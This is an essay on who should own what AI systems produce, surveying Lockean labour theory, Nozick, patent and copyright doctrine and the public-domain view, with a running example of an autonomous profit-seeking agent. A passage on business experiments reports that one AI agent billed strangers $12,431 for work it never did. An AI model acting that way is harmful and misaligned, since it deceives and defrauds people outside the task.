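# Who Should Own What AI Produces as Human Input Falls

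## What AI produces and who could claim it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, make images, propose new drugs, prove mathematical results and sell services. AI output means anything of value that such a system produces, including money. An output may belong to no one, or someone may hold title to it, meaning the legal right to sell it and to keep others from using it. The main private claimants are the user, who sets the system to work, and the model owner, the company that trained the underlying model and controls access to it. Human input is the effort and choices that people put into a particular output, and as it falls, these claims get harder to judge.

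Most of the public debate about AI and property has been over training data. In *To Whom Does the World Belong?*, Hartley calls this the input problem and distinguishes it from the output problem, the question of who owns what AI systems make. Hartley cites an estimate that AI services may become a trillion-dollar market by 2032, and thinks the patents, images and films they produce will be worth more than the services themselves. That is a guess, and it assumes the law will treat these outputs as property, which is doubtful for many of them.

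### One instruction, five products

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and make payments, to find something it can sell at a profit. The user then leaves it alone. The agent decides to offer small drug laboratories a service that ranks chemical compounds by how likely they are to work. It writes an advertisement and a program to do the ranking, then proves a lemma (a minor mathematical result that helps prove a larger one) that makes the program faster. While testing the program, it finds a molecule that looks like a promising drug. Customers pay $50,000 in fees.

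The fees are the most optimistic part of the story. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, three leading models each devised and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business got 1,000 dollars, a US bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting, and that the rules allowed no human help. All fifteen lost money. Together they took in 825.91 dollars from 12 sales and finished 2,742 dollars down, before computing costs. But three days is a short time to find customers, and an older Andon project has gone better. An agent has run a vending machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic for about a year, and Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts humans could do much better (Fortune, 2026). Petersson has an interest in saying so, but 50,000 dollars is no longer a fanciful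 figure.

No single body of law covers the five products.

| Product | Rule that would apply | What a right-holder could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Copyright | Copying the words and pictures, but not borrowing the sales idea |
| Program | Copyright in the code; trade secret while the code stays hidden | Copying or stealing the code, but not writing a different program for the same job |
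| Candidate molecule | Patent; trade secret until publication | With a patent, making, using or selling it, even by someone who found it independently |
| Lemma | None, once published | Nothing |
| 50,000 dollars | Ordinary ownership of money | Taking or spending it |

Every jurisdiction that has decided the point requires a human author for copyright and a human inventor for patents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the first three rows are in doubt. Trade secret protection depends on secrecy rather than authorship. It covers information that is valuable because others lack it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A program that gets no copyright might therefore still be protected as a trade secret while it is kept on the user's own server.

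The molecule must also have a known use to be patented. Gabison, in *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?*, cites *In re Fisher*, a 2005 case in which a US appeals court upheld the refusal of a patent on what were only starting points for further research. The court repeated an older line that "a patent is not a hunting license". An agent that generates thousands of plausible molecules without evidence of what any of them does may have produced only starting points too. Nobody could own the lemma, even if a human mathematician had found it, because copyright and patent law don't cover facts and abstract ideas.

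That leaves the money. A bank balance is strictly a claim against a bank, so it would not count as property on a narrow view that includes only physical things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) also describes a broader view, on which any transferable right is property, including bank balances and patents. The broader view suits AI output much better, since hardly any of it is physical. The account holder generally owns the fees, whether or not a person did anything to earn them.

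### The bundle of rights

Lawyers and philosophers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The standard list comes from the legal scholar A. M. Honoré, who named eleven "incidents" of ownership in 1961. *Property*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out all eleven. Four matter most for AI output: the rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, sell it and receive the income from it. One person can hold some of these rights without the rest. In a trust, for example, a trustee manages the assets and somebody else gets the income.

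To use a car or a house, an owner has to be able to exclude others, because two people cannot drive the same car to different places at once. But if a rival runs a copy of the ranking program, the user's copy works exactly as before, and the user loses only the ability to charge much for it. Title to AI output is therefore mainly a right to exclude others, and its value lies in the price it lets the holder charge.

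Some theorists reject the bundle picture because they think it loses the plain idea of a thing being someone's, an objection with some force for simple possessions such as umbrellas and toothbrushes. Others keep the idea that ownership has a core but disagree about what it is. The legal scholar Larissa Katz, whose work both encyclopedias discuss, places it less in exclusion than in the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource. Her account is awkward for AI output, because a model owner decides which jobs its model will take on and can withdraw access. It therefore keeps considerable agenda-setting power over future output even where the user holds title to all of it.

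### The candidates

The user chose the goal, paid for the run and would have borne the loss. Gabison calls this party the operator, and thought operators had the strongest legal claim to AI-made inventions, though nobody would have copyright in AI-made art. Gabison wrote before US courts had ruled on AI inventors.

The case for the model owner begins with the fact that the output would not exist without the model. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) describes a school of thought that gives ownership to whoever played the main financial and technical role in building the system, especially where the user contributed little. Gabison sees a possible precedent in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that a farmer could not grow new crops from soybeans carrying Monsanto's patented trait, since each harvest copied the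 invention. A court could extend that reasoning to AI systems built by another AI system. Applying it to the advertisement would be harder, because the advertisement is not a copy of the model. Some companies license a model, retrain it on their own data and sell the result, and Slashdot's extracts from Hartley's essay include them as separate claimants.

The people whose work trained the model also have a claim, and some authors have pressed it in court. Their difficulty is the amount of training data. Hartley cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of about ten trillion words, and nobody can say whose words contributed to a particular lemma. Their claim looks more workable as a share in a common pool of income than as ownership of individual outputs.

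A few scholars favor legal personhood for autonomous systems, which could let an AI own what it makes. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) objects that this would give rights to something unable to exercise them. In a passage that Longreads reprints, Hartley adds that AIs have no domicile or civic duties, and that they cannot own property or accumulate and spend money. The point about money is now dated. Andon's agents ran bank accounts, and in May 2026 the banking company Meow began offering to let an agent form a limited liability company and open an account for it (Arvanaghi 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). The money in such an account still belongs to the company, and the agent handles it much as an employee would.

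People often confuse the two remaining candidates, nobody and the state, because both sound like "everyone". Output with no owner is in the public domain, so anyone may use it and no one holds the bundle's right to exclude others. Under public ownership, the state or a fund for all citizens holds title or a share of the income, and the right to exclude is in public hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between common property, such as a park open to all, and collective property, whose use the community decides as a body.

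If the molecule is in the public domain, any drug company may make it without paying, and the firms with factories and sales forces will probably earn the most from it. Under public ownership, the state could license it to one firm, charge a royalty and pay the proceeds to citizens, or it could refuse to license it at all. The 50,000 dollars in fees could be publicly owned but could not be in the public domain, because someone has to hold the money.

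### Four steps of falling human input

How strong each claim looks depends on how much people did, and that amount falls in four steps.

1. The AI is a tool. A person writes the advertisement, and the system corrects the grammar or suggests a headline.
2. The AI is a prompted generator. A person types a description, the system writes the whole advertisement, and the person picks a version.
3. The AI is a supervised agent. It plans and carries out a job of many stages, while a person comments, approves or supplies a password.
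4. The AI is an agent that sets its own tasks. A person gives a broad aim, such as profit, and the system decides what to make.

The running example is at the fourth step. Nobody asked for a lemma.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale that sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI at each level. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but cannot take over the work. An approver is needed only when the agent gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an off-switch. Even the observer asked for that particular report, so the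 scale stops a little short of an agent that chooses what to produce.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the system is. This matters because if ownership depends on human input, a company can design the system to require some. It can have the agent stop before the last stage and wait for a click, and Feng and colleagues already worry about bored users who approve whatever appears. A rule about human input has to define which input counts, or the parties will supply whatever takes the least effort.

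Fully autonomous agents, the fourth step, are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Andon's businesses came close for three days, since the models chose what to sell. However, Faisal notes that one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, filed 21 requests for human help that the rules did not allow.

Beyond this point, even the agent's owner may be hard to identify. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter that gathers stories from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects payment by itself. It would keep running even if the record of its owner disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen considers agents that create other agents without instructions, and suggests that nobody owns the new ones. Fagan disagrees, partly because ownerless agents could escape tax and undercut everyone who pays it. If an agent can be traced to an originator,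 Fagan would apply accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. Otherwise, first possession would usually apply, and the agent would go to whoever first gained control of it. This approach is sensible for the newsletter's earnings but less helpful in the running example, where the user only rents the agent.

### Three grounds for title

The labor-desert argument, which goes back to John Locke, is that people deserve to own what their labor produces. Whoever put the work into an output therefore has the best claim to it.

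The incentive argument justifies ownership by its results, since people will invest in making useful things if they can charge for them. Under this argument, ownership should exist where it leads to production that would not otherwise happen, and should go to the party whose effort depends on it.

The argument for putting AI output in the public domain is that if no person made a thing, no person has grounds to exclude others from it, so it belongs to everyone.

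### Title, income and concentration

Concentration is the degree to which income, wealth or control sits with a few holders. Counting titles does not measure it, because the income from a thing can go to someone who has no title to it. If the user owns all five products and the model owner charges 45,000 dollars for the run, the user has all the titles but is left with 5,000 dollars. A user with no title to the program may still collect fees for as long as customers find the service convenient and no rival copies it. Contracts also affect who gets the rights and income, and IP STARS argues that terms of service have been the main source of rights in AI output for the past three years.

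For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven agents 300 dollars, a computer and the order to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had no revenue. One had billed strangers 12,431 dollars for work it never did, and the researchers voided the invoices. The agents ran up about 2,800 dollars in charges for using the models and 360 dollars in other spending, so nearly nine-tenths of the outlay went on access to AI. A business with real customers would have a different ratio, but it would also pay for access to AI.

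The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that under private property, owners can sell, give and bequeath what they have, and wealth may end up widely spread or in very few hands without anyone being responsible for the overall pattern. Governments address the distribution of wealth separately, through tax and welfare. In the example, a government could leave every title with the user and tax the 50,000 dollars, or buy shares in the model owner and receive part of the 45,000.

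## Philosophical arguments from labor and desert

In Chapter V of the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke asks how one person can come to own part of the earth without the others' consent if God gave it to all people in common. His answer is the source of the labor-desert argument.

1. Every person owns their own person, and nobody else has a right to it.
2. A person's labor therefore belongs to that person as well.
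3. Someone who takes a thing out of the state nature left it in mixes labor with it, and so joins something owned to something unowned.
4. Nobody else can now take the thing without taking the labor in it, so the common right to it ends.
5. The title holds at least where the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others, and it covers only as much as the owner can use before it spoils.

The standard example is a man eating acorns he picked up under an oak. Locke asks when the acorns became his, and answers that it must have been when he gathered them, because nothing he did later could have made them his. He did not need anyone's consent, since people who waited for all mankind to agree would starve. The two limits stop people from taking as much as they like. A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because plenty of water is left for others, but if he lets his venison rot,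 he has taken his neighbor's share.

All of these examples are physical. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, notes that people have wrongly credited the treatise with an explicit defense of intellectual property, and builds one from the duty not to harm others. If someone has piled up apples in a wood full of equally good ones, a stranger who takes the pile can only be trying to avoid the work of picking. Gordon argues that a person who copies a song purely to sell it commits the same wrong. The composer still has the song, but had planned to live on the royalties, and losing them can hurt as much as having food stolen. The argument protects only people who labored for some purpose, because Gordon does not count "aimless effort" as labor.

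### Mixing and deserving

The five steps do not include a claim that the gatherer deserves the acorns. Goold and Simon (2022) emphasize this in *Lucky IP*. On their reading, title follows from the mixing itself, so it doesn't matter whether the labor was long or unpleasant. A different argument is that people who create something valuable deserve to have it. Locke's text also gives this argument some support. He credits labor with nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, then raises the figure to ninety-nine hundredths for most of them. The philosopher Kenneth Himma considers the talk of mixing too metaphorical and would base the case for ownership on the creation of new value.

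Under the mixing version, a small effort, such as typing one sentence into an AI system, might earn title to everything the system produces in response, but under the desert version it earns only something small. How small depends partly on moral intuition, which experimenters have tried to measure.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found problems with basing ownership on either mixing labor with a thing or adding value to it. Mixing what one owns with what one doesn't might be a way of losing the first rather than gaining the second, as when a man pours his can of tomato juice into the sea. It is also unclear how much the laborer would own. An astronaut who clears a patch of Mars could claim the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Basing ownership on added value avoids some of these problems, but Nozick asks why the laborer should then get the whole object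 and not just the added value. He says nobody has devised a workable scheme for owning added value alone.

Mancilla, in *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea*, uses the example of juice poured into the sea to question what breeders of genetically modified organisms claim to own. The example applies at least as well to AI output. When a person writes an advertisement and the system fixes the grammar, the system's contribution is the juice and the person's is the sea. The roles are reversed when the person types one sentence and the system writes the rest. The objection doesn't establish how much labor ownership requires, but it makes it hard to believe that any amount, however small, gives a person title to the whole product.

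Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, argues that labor, desert or respect for a person's autonomy produces only a weak claim that others should not interfere. The claim becomes property if the taking leaves nobody worse off than they were just before it, because then nobody has grounds to complain. This avoids Nozick's tomato juice objection, because even a weak basis can support a weak claim.

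However, Moore also says that a comparable claim can override a weak one. This is not a problem for a cook who invents a noodle recipe, because the cook has no rival. But at least two people, the user and the model owner, have weak claims to the same AI-generated molecule. The obvious way to choose between them is to ask who contributed more, which reintroduces desert.

### The servant and the horse

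In section 28, Locke lists three things that become his without anyone's consent: grass his horse has eaten, turf his servant has cut, and ore he has dug himself. He attributes his ownership of all three to "the labour that was mine", though he did only the digging.

The servant's case makes sense as a purchase: the servant owned his labor and sold it for wages, so the master owns what it produces. Companies need something like this to own anything on Lockean grounds, since they have no bodies and acquire everything through the people they pay. An AI system hasn't sold its labor, because it never owned any. It is more like the horse, whose owner gets the grass just by owning the animal. This is close to accession, the rule by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf.

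The passage supports the owner of a machine but weakens the rest of the theory, because self-ownership was supposed to explain how people come to own things, and it plays no part in the horse's grazing. The owner's claim to the grass is only as good as his claim to the horse. Likewise, a claim to a model's output depends on a claim to the model, which has to be traced back to the work of its engineers and to the writing they trained it on, much of which belonged to other people.

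In the running example, the user hires an agent for a single run. Locke does not discuss hired horses, so it is unclear whether the user or the model owner counts as the machine's owner. A user who pays for the run resembles the master, who owned the work but not the worker. That seems the better reading when the user pays a market price. If the model owner runs the agent on its own account, it is both master and horse owner, and it gets everything the agent produces.

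Scale is also a problem. Locke could accept appropriation partly because one man's labor could subdue only a small part of the earth, which kept holdings to "a very moderate Proportion". He accepted that money had since allowed larger holdings. A few servants and horses raise the natural limit somewhat, but a firm that can run a million agents has almost no limit. If the agents' work counts as the firm's labor, the amount the firm can acquire depends on how many computers it can afford.

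### How little a user can do

In 2015, the legal scholar Mark Lemley pointed out that intellectual property doesn't follow labor very closely, because it gives valuable patents to accidental discoverers and valuable copyrights to photographers who happened to be in the right place. Goold and Simon call this the luck objection. They answer that these people nearly always labor as well, and that Locke set no demanding minimum. Their reply is roughly that typing a prompt takes a few seconds, but so does picking up an acorn, which Locke counted as labor.

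One of their cases is Abraham Zapruder, who happened to be filming when an assassin shot President Kennedy. Zapruder had rejected his office window as a vantage point and climbed a four-foot concrete block despite his vertigo. The teenager who filmed the murder of George Floyd on her phone did much less, but on a mixing theory she still put in enough labor to own her video.

The closest parallel to an AI system is the case of the photographer David Slater. By his account, macaques in Indonesia shied away from him, so he set up a camera with a remote trigger, stood back, and let them take pictures of themselves for half an hour. He had trekked to find them, chosen and adjusted the equipment, and watched them over several days. Goold and Simon think the pictures were partly the product of his labor.

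Goold and Simon do not think pure flukes earn ownership. In the film *Forrest Gump*, the hero wipes his muddy face on a yellow shirt and leaves a smiley face on it, which on their view gives him no claim to the design. Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday to find mold growing in a dish. They regard the mold as luck, but think the work of isolating penicillin from it could earn a property right. They are inclined to count an act as relevant labor when the person does it with creative intentions.

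A user who has an advertisement in mind, describes it and revises the description passes this test fairly easily. Curating is harder to judge. Someone who generates five hundred images and keeps one has done something like gathering, and Locke even treats a hare as belonging to the person hunting it before he catches it. But anyone who copies the chosen image saves himself only the work of searching. If another user could get an equally good picture on the first attempt, the search involved hardly any labor for the copier to take.

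Merely commissioning a work involves even less labor. A patron owns a portrait because he bought it from the painter, whose labor gave the painter something to sell. A user who tells an agent to make a profit and walks away is in the patron's position, except that the only possible seller is the model owner. The user in the running example paid for the run and would have borne the loss. Those are reasons to let investors earn a return, as the incentive argument holds, but they aren't labor. Elmahjub, a legal scholar, goes further and rejects desert as a ground for owning any AI output.

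Gordon also thinks the scope of a laborer's purpose helps define the scope of the resulting rights. The user wanted money, so the claim to the $50,000 in fees is better than the claim to the lemma, which nobody had been looking for. The molecule resembles Fleming's mold. A user who took it to a laboratory and spent a year finding out what it does would have a much stronger claim to the resulting drug.

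The argument from luck has a gap, however. Most of what Zapruder didn't contribute to his film came from chance, so nobody else had a claim to it. A prompter instead relies mostly on a model that some people built, using texts that other people wrote. Even if a small effort can earn title when the rest is luck, it may not when the rest is other people's work.

Goold and Simon also separate whether someone deserves a right from how much that right should be worth. A person can deserve a copyright without deserving everything the market will pay under present copyright law. Prompters could therefore be given a short or narrow right. This fits the desert version of the argument better than an all-or-nothing rule does, though somebody would still have to decide how short and how narrow the right should be.

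In *Locke, Meet Claude*, an essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier (2026) argues that a personalized AI system is partly the product of its user's labor. People increasingly fit AI systems to their own values and goals, and agents may soon have access to users' emails and files. Frazier concludes that a personalized system is a form of property, and that governments should need a better reason to interfere with it.

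Frazier's argument is about the tool and is directed at the state. It does not address who owns what the tool makes. One could add the horse example and conclude that a user who owns the agent owns its output. But the user's labor went into the settings, instructions and stored history, while the underlying model is the same one that other customers rent, so a user who left the service with all the personal files would not have an agent.

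### The model owner has already sold its labor

Building a model takes far more skilled work than writing any prompt. In *New Ownership Hierarchy for AI Creations*, Zur (2024) proposes that the output of simpler AI systems should belong to whoever made the system, "the creator of the creator". When a system creates with no human contribution, which Zur thinks has begun to happen, its maker would get a new, weaker set of rights as compensation for the money and labor spent on building it.

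But the maker has usually been paid already. Locke counts the labor in a loaf of bread as including the work of the plowman, the reaper and the baker, and also that of the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plow. Yet nobody thinks the plowmaker owns a share of every loaf, because the farmer bought the plow. A model owner that charges 45,000 dollars for a run has sold its contribution in the same way.

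A price too low to cover the labor doesn't entitle an AI company to what its users produce, just as a plowmaker who sells at a loss doesn't own the bread. A company might still make this argument, since many AI services are cheap or free. If it kept its price down in return for a share of what users produce, it should be able to show the agreement, and its claim then rests on contract.

Gordon's requirement of purpose is also a problem for the model owner, whose engineers set out to build a system that could do many things and had never heard of this molecule. Goold and Simon count a photographer's years of practice toward a picture, and one could count years of engineering in the same way, but the photographer in their example also took the picture.

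These objections are much weaker when the company keeps its best model to itself and sells what the model makes. In that case no customer has paid for the labor, and the same firm built the system and set it to work. The company therefore has a stronger labor claim if it withholds its model than if it rents it out, which is uncomfortable for anyone worried about concentration. Its claim weakens again if one model builds the next, because its people then contribute less and less to the model as well.

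### Whether an AI could deserve its output

Under the mixing argument, the AI would have to own itself before it could own anything else. Zur suggests a way to meet this condition. In the *Second Treatise*, human beings are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, yet they own what they make. Human beings in turn make AI systems, so an AI that reached human capabilities, including consciousness, could own its creations as people own theirs.

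If makers own what they make, people own the AI, as Zur accepts, and they also own what it produces, just as the horse's owner owns the grass. The AI can keep its output only if its makers give up their claim to it, as God does in this scheme. The parallel is awkward here because an AI company could use the income from a drug, whereas God has no use for the acorns people gather. Parents may be a better comparison, since Zur calls childbirth the nearest human equivalent of divine creation. Parents don't own their grown children's earnings, but that is because the children are persons and has little to do with who made them.

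Zur does not think any present system qualifies, relying mainly on John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give the right answers without understanding them. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and they have no agreed test for machine consciousness, so a law with this threshold would be very hard to apply.

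If an AI agent isn't conscious, the desert version fails more simply, because it is hard to see how copying the agent's lemma could harm it or how a reward could benefit it. The agent might still meet Gordon's requirement of purpose, since it pursues goals. Nozick wonders whether people who made things without effort, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who trail flowers in their wake, would have a lesser claim to what they made. A system that experiences nothing gives up even less than they do. Lawmakers could still let AI systems hold property, as they let companies hold it, without deciding that the systems deserve any.

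### Enough and as good

A claimant who has labored enough must still leave "enough and as good" for others. Human authors rarely have trouble with this condition, since writing one novel leaves plenty of others to write. Zur repeats the common view that ideas are unlimited, so taking one is like drinking from Locke's river, which leaves plenty of water for everyone else.

This is less clear when machines do the taking. Suppose a company's agents generate every plausible variant of a class of molecules, and the company claims them all. Gordon holds that no amount of work gives anyone a right to impair other people's access to the common, so on this view the company's spending on computing would not justify its claim.

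Nozick adopts a weaker condition. An appropriation fails if it makes others worse off because they can no longer use the thing, but it doesn't matter that they have fewer things left to appropriate, or that they lose customers to a new competitor. A medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals may charge what he likes, since without him there would be no drug. But someone else would probably have made a patented invention later, so Nozick would let independent inventors use their own inventions, and suggests that a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken.

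That rule of thumb has drastic consequences for AI output. If ten thousand laboratories can rent the same agent, another laboratory might well find the molecule within weeks. By the reasoning of Nozick, one of the firmest defenders of private property, the patent should then last for weeks rather than the usual twenty years. The case for such a short term does not extend to the years of testing that turn a molecule into a drug, because the agent has not made that testing any easier to repeat.

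The waste limit also applies to things that cannot rot, such as a patented molecule that its owner leaves unused. Gordon thinks the limit might stop a misanthropic inventor from destroying the notes for a cancer cure. Frazier applies it to AI, asking whether some firms hold more than their share of training data or computing power. Computing power fits the limit poorly, as Frazier partly concedes, because its owners will probably use all of it. Wasting it would have to mean something other than leaving chips idle, such as shutting out researchers who need them.

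### The people whose work trained the model

Frazier's hoarders of data include film studios that use copyright to keep their work out of training. The people who made the films, books and pictures can argue the opposite from the same chapter, because their labor is in the model and most of them, unlike the plowmaker, never sold it.

An old objection to intellectual property holds that every invention is a social product, so giving it to the inventor is like giving a dam to whoever laid the last brick. Moore replies that by this reasoning no student could deserve a grade, since students also build on a shared culture, and that "society" is too vague a thing to own a dam. Both replies are weaker in the case of AI. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay does not deserve the grade, and a user who types one line does resemble someone laying the last brick. The other contributors are particular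 people, many of them named on their work, rather than a vague "society."

Deciding which of them has a claim to a given output requires a test of contribution. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an output infringes on an existing work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Let C be the collection of training works and g(C) everything a system trained on C can generate. An output depends on a work c if it is in g(C) but would not be if c were removed from C.

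As a simplified example, suppose five novels sit at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10 on a scale from plain to ornate, and the system can produce any blend of them. It can then write anything from 0 to 10. Without the most ornate novel it could get only as far as 9, so everything above 9 depends on that novel. Likewise, everything below 1 depends on the plainest. The remaining 80 percent of the range depends on no single novel, because if any one were missing, the system could still cover that range by blending the others.

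Liang and Lu prove that if extreme works are rare enough and come from all directions, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks to zero as training data grows. They think genre fiction and commercial films may be like this. But if breakthroughs keep going far beyond all earlier work, as they might in avant-garde art, a good part of the possible outputs can still depend on individual works however much the data grows.

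Another of their results should worry artists, because it implies that many imitations could weaken the original author's claim. Suppose the system writes an imitation at 9.5, which depends on the most ornate novel, and the imitation is then added to the training data. The system no longer needs the novel to write anything up to 9.5.

The test also has practical problems, since retraining a large model without each work in turn would cost far too much. Liang and Lu suggest approximations, such as checking whether other models that never saw the work produce similar things. More fundamentally, they measure whether a work was necessary, not how much labor went into it. The author of the novel at 4 may have worked harder than anyone and still has no claim, because the neighboring books cover the same ground. Each of a million authors can be dispensable in this sense even though the model would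 be useless if all their works were removed. But Liang and Lu show that authors who claim together can have a case against outputs that none of them could challenge alone.

Hartley reports that GPT-4 was trained on about ten trillion words, so a book of 100,000 words would be one part in a hundred million of the training data. If the writers received all of the 50,000 dollars in fees, the book's share would be a twentieth of a cent. If they received the whole trillion dollars a year that Hartley cites as an estimate of the market for AI services, its share would be 10,000 dollars a year. That second figure is a ceiling, and word count is a crude measure of anybody's contribution, but the comparison shows why a payment from pooled income is conceivable when a share in each advertisement is not.

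Title would leave the contributors worse off, because it is a right to exclude others. If each of several million people could forbid the sale of the advertisement, nobody could sell it. For much the same reason, Locke denied that the acorn gatherer needed everyone's consent.

Nozick's tomato juice example helps to show what the contributors can reasonably ask for. The man in the example poured out his own can, but if somebody else had taken it and poured it into the sea, that person would owe him for the juice, though he still would not own the sea. Anthropic's 2025 settlement of a lawsuit by book authors follows this pattern. The company agreed to pay them 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book. The settlement concerned Anthropic's downloading of the books from pirate libraries, and it gave the authors no share in what the company's models produce.

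## Philosophical and legal arguments for the public domain

If neither the user nor the model owner did enough to earn an output, perhaps nobody should own it. Elmahjub makes the fullest case for this view, focusing on copyright, in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*.

1. Everyone is free to use words, images and ideas unless lawmakers decide otherwise.
2. Lawmakers should restrict that freedom only for a good reason, and whoever wants the restriction has to supply one.
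3. The usual reasons for copyright are that it encourages people to create, rewards their labor, and protects the personality they put into their work. Each reason assumes a person who shaped the work's expression, meaning its particular words, lines or sounds.
4. When someone prompts a generative AI system, the person supplies an idea and the system determines the expression.
5. Raw output, meaning whatever the system returns before anyone edits it, therefore belongs in the public domain. People may own only what they add to it.

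### Why openness is the default

Elmahjub supports the public-domain default mainly with history. The US Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights in order to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", which makes copyright a means to a public end. The first federal copyright act, in 1790, covered only maps, charts and books. Congress added music in 1831, photographs in 1865 and computer programs in 1980. The legal scholar James Boyle has compared the growth of intellectual property to the fencing off of England's common land. But lawmakers have repeatedly extended copyright to new media, and they could extend it to AI output too.

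A better reason for the default is that using a picture, unlike eating one of Locke's acorns, leaves it available to everyone else. Since people can use a picture without owning it, a right to exclude others needs further justification.

Personality is the only one of the three usual reasons that is new here. This view, which goes back to Kant and Hegel, holds that a work extends its author's will into the world, so the author may insist on being named and may object if someone mutilates the work. Elmahjub answers that a model has neither a will nor a reputation. The user has both, but Elmahjub argues that an image cannot carry the user's personality if the user did not form it.

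Some defenders of copyright in AI output hope it would help compensate the people whose work trained the models. Elmahjub points out that the copyright would go to the user, who would owe those people nothing. A levy on training would compensate them more directly.

Even if these arguments are correct, they show only that nobody has an author's claim to the output. Many countries give record producers and broadcasters "neighboring rights", which protect their investment and do not depend on creativity. A legislature could do the same for whoever pays to produce AI output. Elmahjub replies that a legislature creating such a right would be conceding that the output has no author, and that the right's supporters would have to show that the market fails without it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for the public domain depend on evidence about investment. The output's value would not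 be enough to justify a new right, since, as Craig (2025) argues in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, it is a fallacy to infer that somebody should own a thing because it has value.

### Whether sampling breaks the causal chain

Most of the disagreement is over whether the person who writes a prompt determines the expression. A text model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Many image models start from random noise and refine it in steps into a picture that fits the prompt, so the same prompt, such as "Seascape, Turner style", gives a different picture each time. Elmahjub concludes that the prompt is only a starting condition, and that random sampling breaks the causal chain from human intention to finished expression.

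Randomness can't be the deciding factor, though. Many image generators let the user fix the seed, the number from which the software derives its noise, and the same prompt then normally returns the same picture. Fixing the seed gives the user no more control over what the picture looks like. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Can Machines Be Authors* (2019) also argues that machine decisions break the causal link, but attributes the break to unpredictability rather than randomness. This version of the argument is sounder. It depends on how much of the result the person foresaw or chose, which is a matter of degree.

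*There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (Grimmelmann, 2016) gives the example of someone photographing a rough sea, who chooses where to point the camera and when to press the button but doesn't control the waves and spray. The copyright covers them anyway. A composer who picks notes by rolling dice is in a similar position. Grimmelmann calls it a harmless fiction to credit such people with authorship of what chance supplied. Nobody else has a claim to the spray, and the copyright covers only one of countless possible outcomes, so anyone who likes the idea can take another photograph or roll the dice again.

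The fiction is harder to apply when one person designs the process and another sets it off. In 1792 a publisher released a dice game for composing minuets, and a 99-cent phone app now composes them at the tap of a button. The person who taps the button has hardly composed anything, but the programmers did not compose that particular minuet either. Grimmelmann lists six possible results when one person contributes first and another second, ranging from sole ownership by either to ownership by nobody. Someone who writes a string quartet with notation software owns the quartet. If a program shows the same fireworks whenever anyone presses the space bar, the programmer owns the animation. If someone opens Microsoft Word and immediately prints, the page is blank and there is nothing to own.

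Grimmelmann argues that computers are not authors, that the people around them sometimes are, and that no single rule suits all computer-generated works. This counts against a blanket public-domain rule as much as against a blanket rule of ownership. Elmahjub misreads this argument when citing Grimmelmann as someone who welcomes the flow of computer-made works into the commons.

But for the agent in the running example, Grimmelmann's method seems to lead to Elmahjub's conclusion. The advertisement has much more in it than the blank page, but none of it comes from the user's request for something that would sell at a profit, and the model's engineers did not write it either.

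Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), regard today's machines as faithful agents of the people who design or use them, and think that in many cases the designer or user has done enough to be an author. They call a work "authorless" only when both are too remote from the result. Tushnet (2018), commenting on their article, would call more works authorless, and would not credit programmers with outputs they could not have predicted.

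### Six hundred prompts

Jason Allen used more than 600 rounds of prompting to make the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which the US Copyright Office refused to register. Cases like this are the hardest for the public-domain view. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, expects creativity to lie increasingly in asking the right questions and thinks finding the right prompt will sometimes be an art in itself.

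The number of attempts is a poor guide to how much a person contributed. Suppose two people each generate 600 pictures. The first presses the same button every time and keeps the best picture. Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to single out one item from 1,024, so choosing one picture from 600 amounts to fewer than ten such decisions, for an image of perhaps a million pixels. The second person decides much more, because they have a definite picture in mind, see where each attempt falls short and rewrite the prompt to correct it.

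A Chinese court applied a different test in March 2025. The designer Feng Runjuan used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair, and sued when someone else commercialized the design. She admitted that she could not generate the same pictures again, and the court took this as a sign that the program had made the design decisions. But the photographer of the rough sea could not take the same picture again either. A user could also meet the test by writing down the seed, which takes no creativity.

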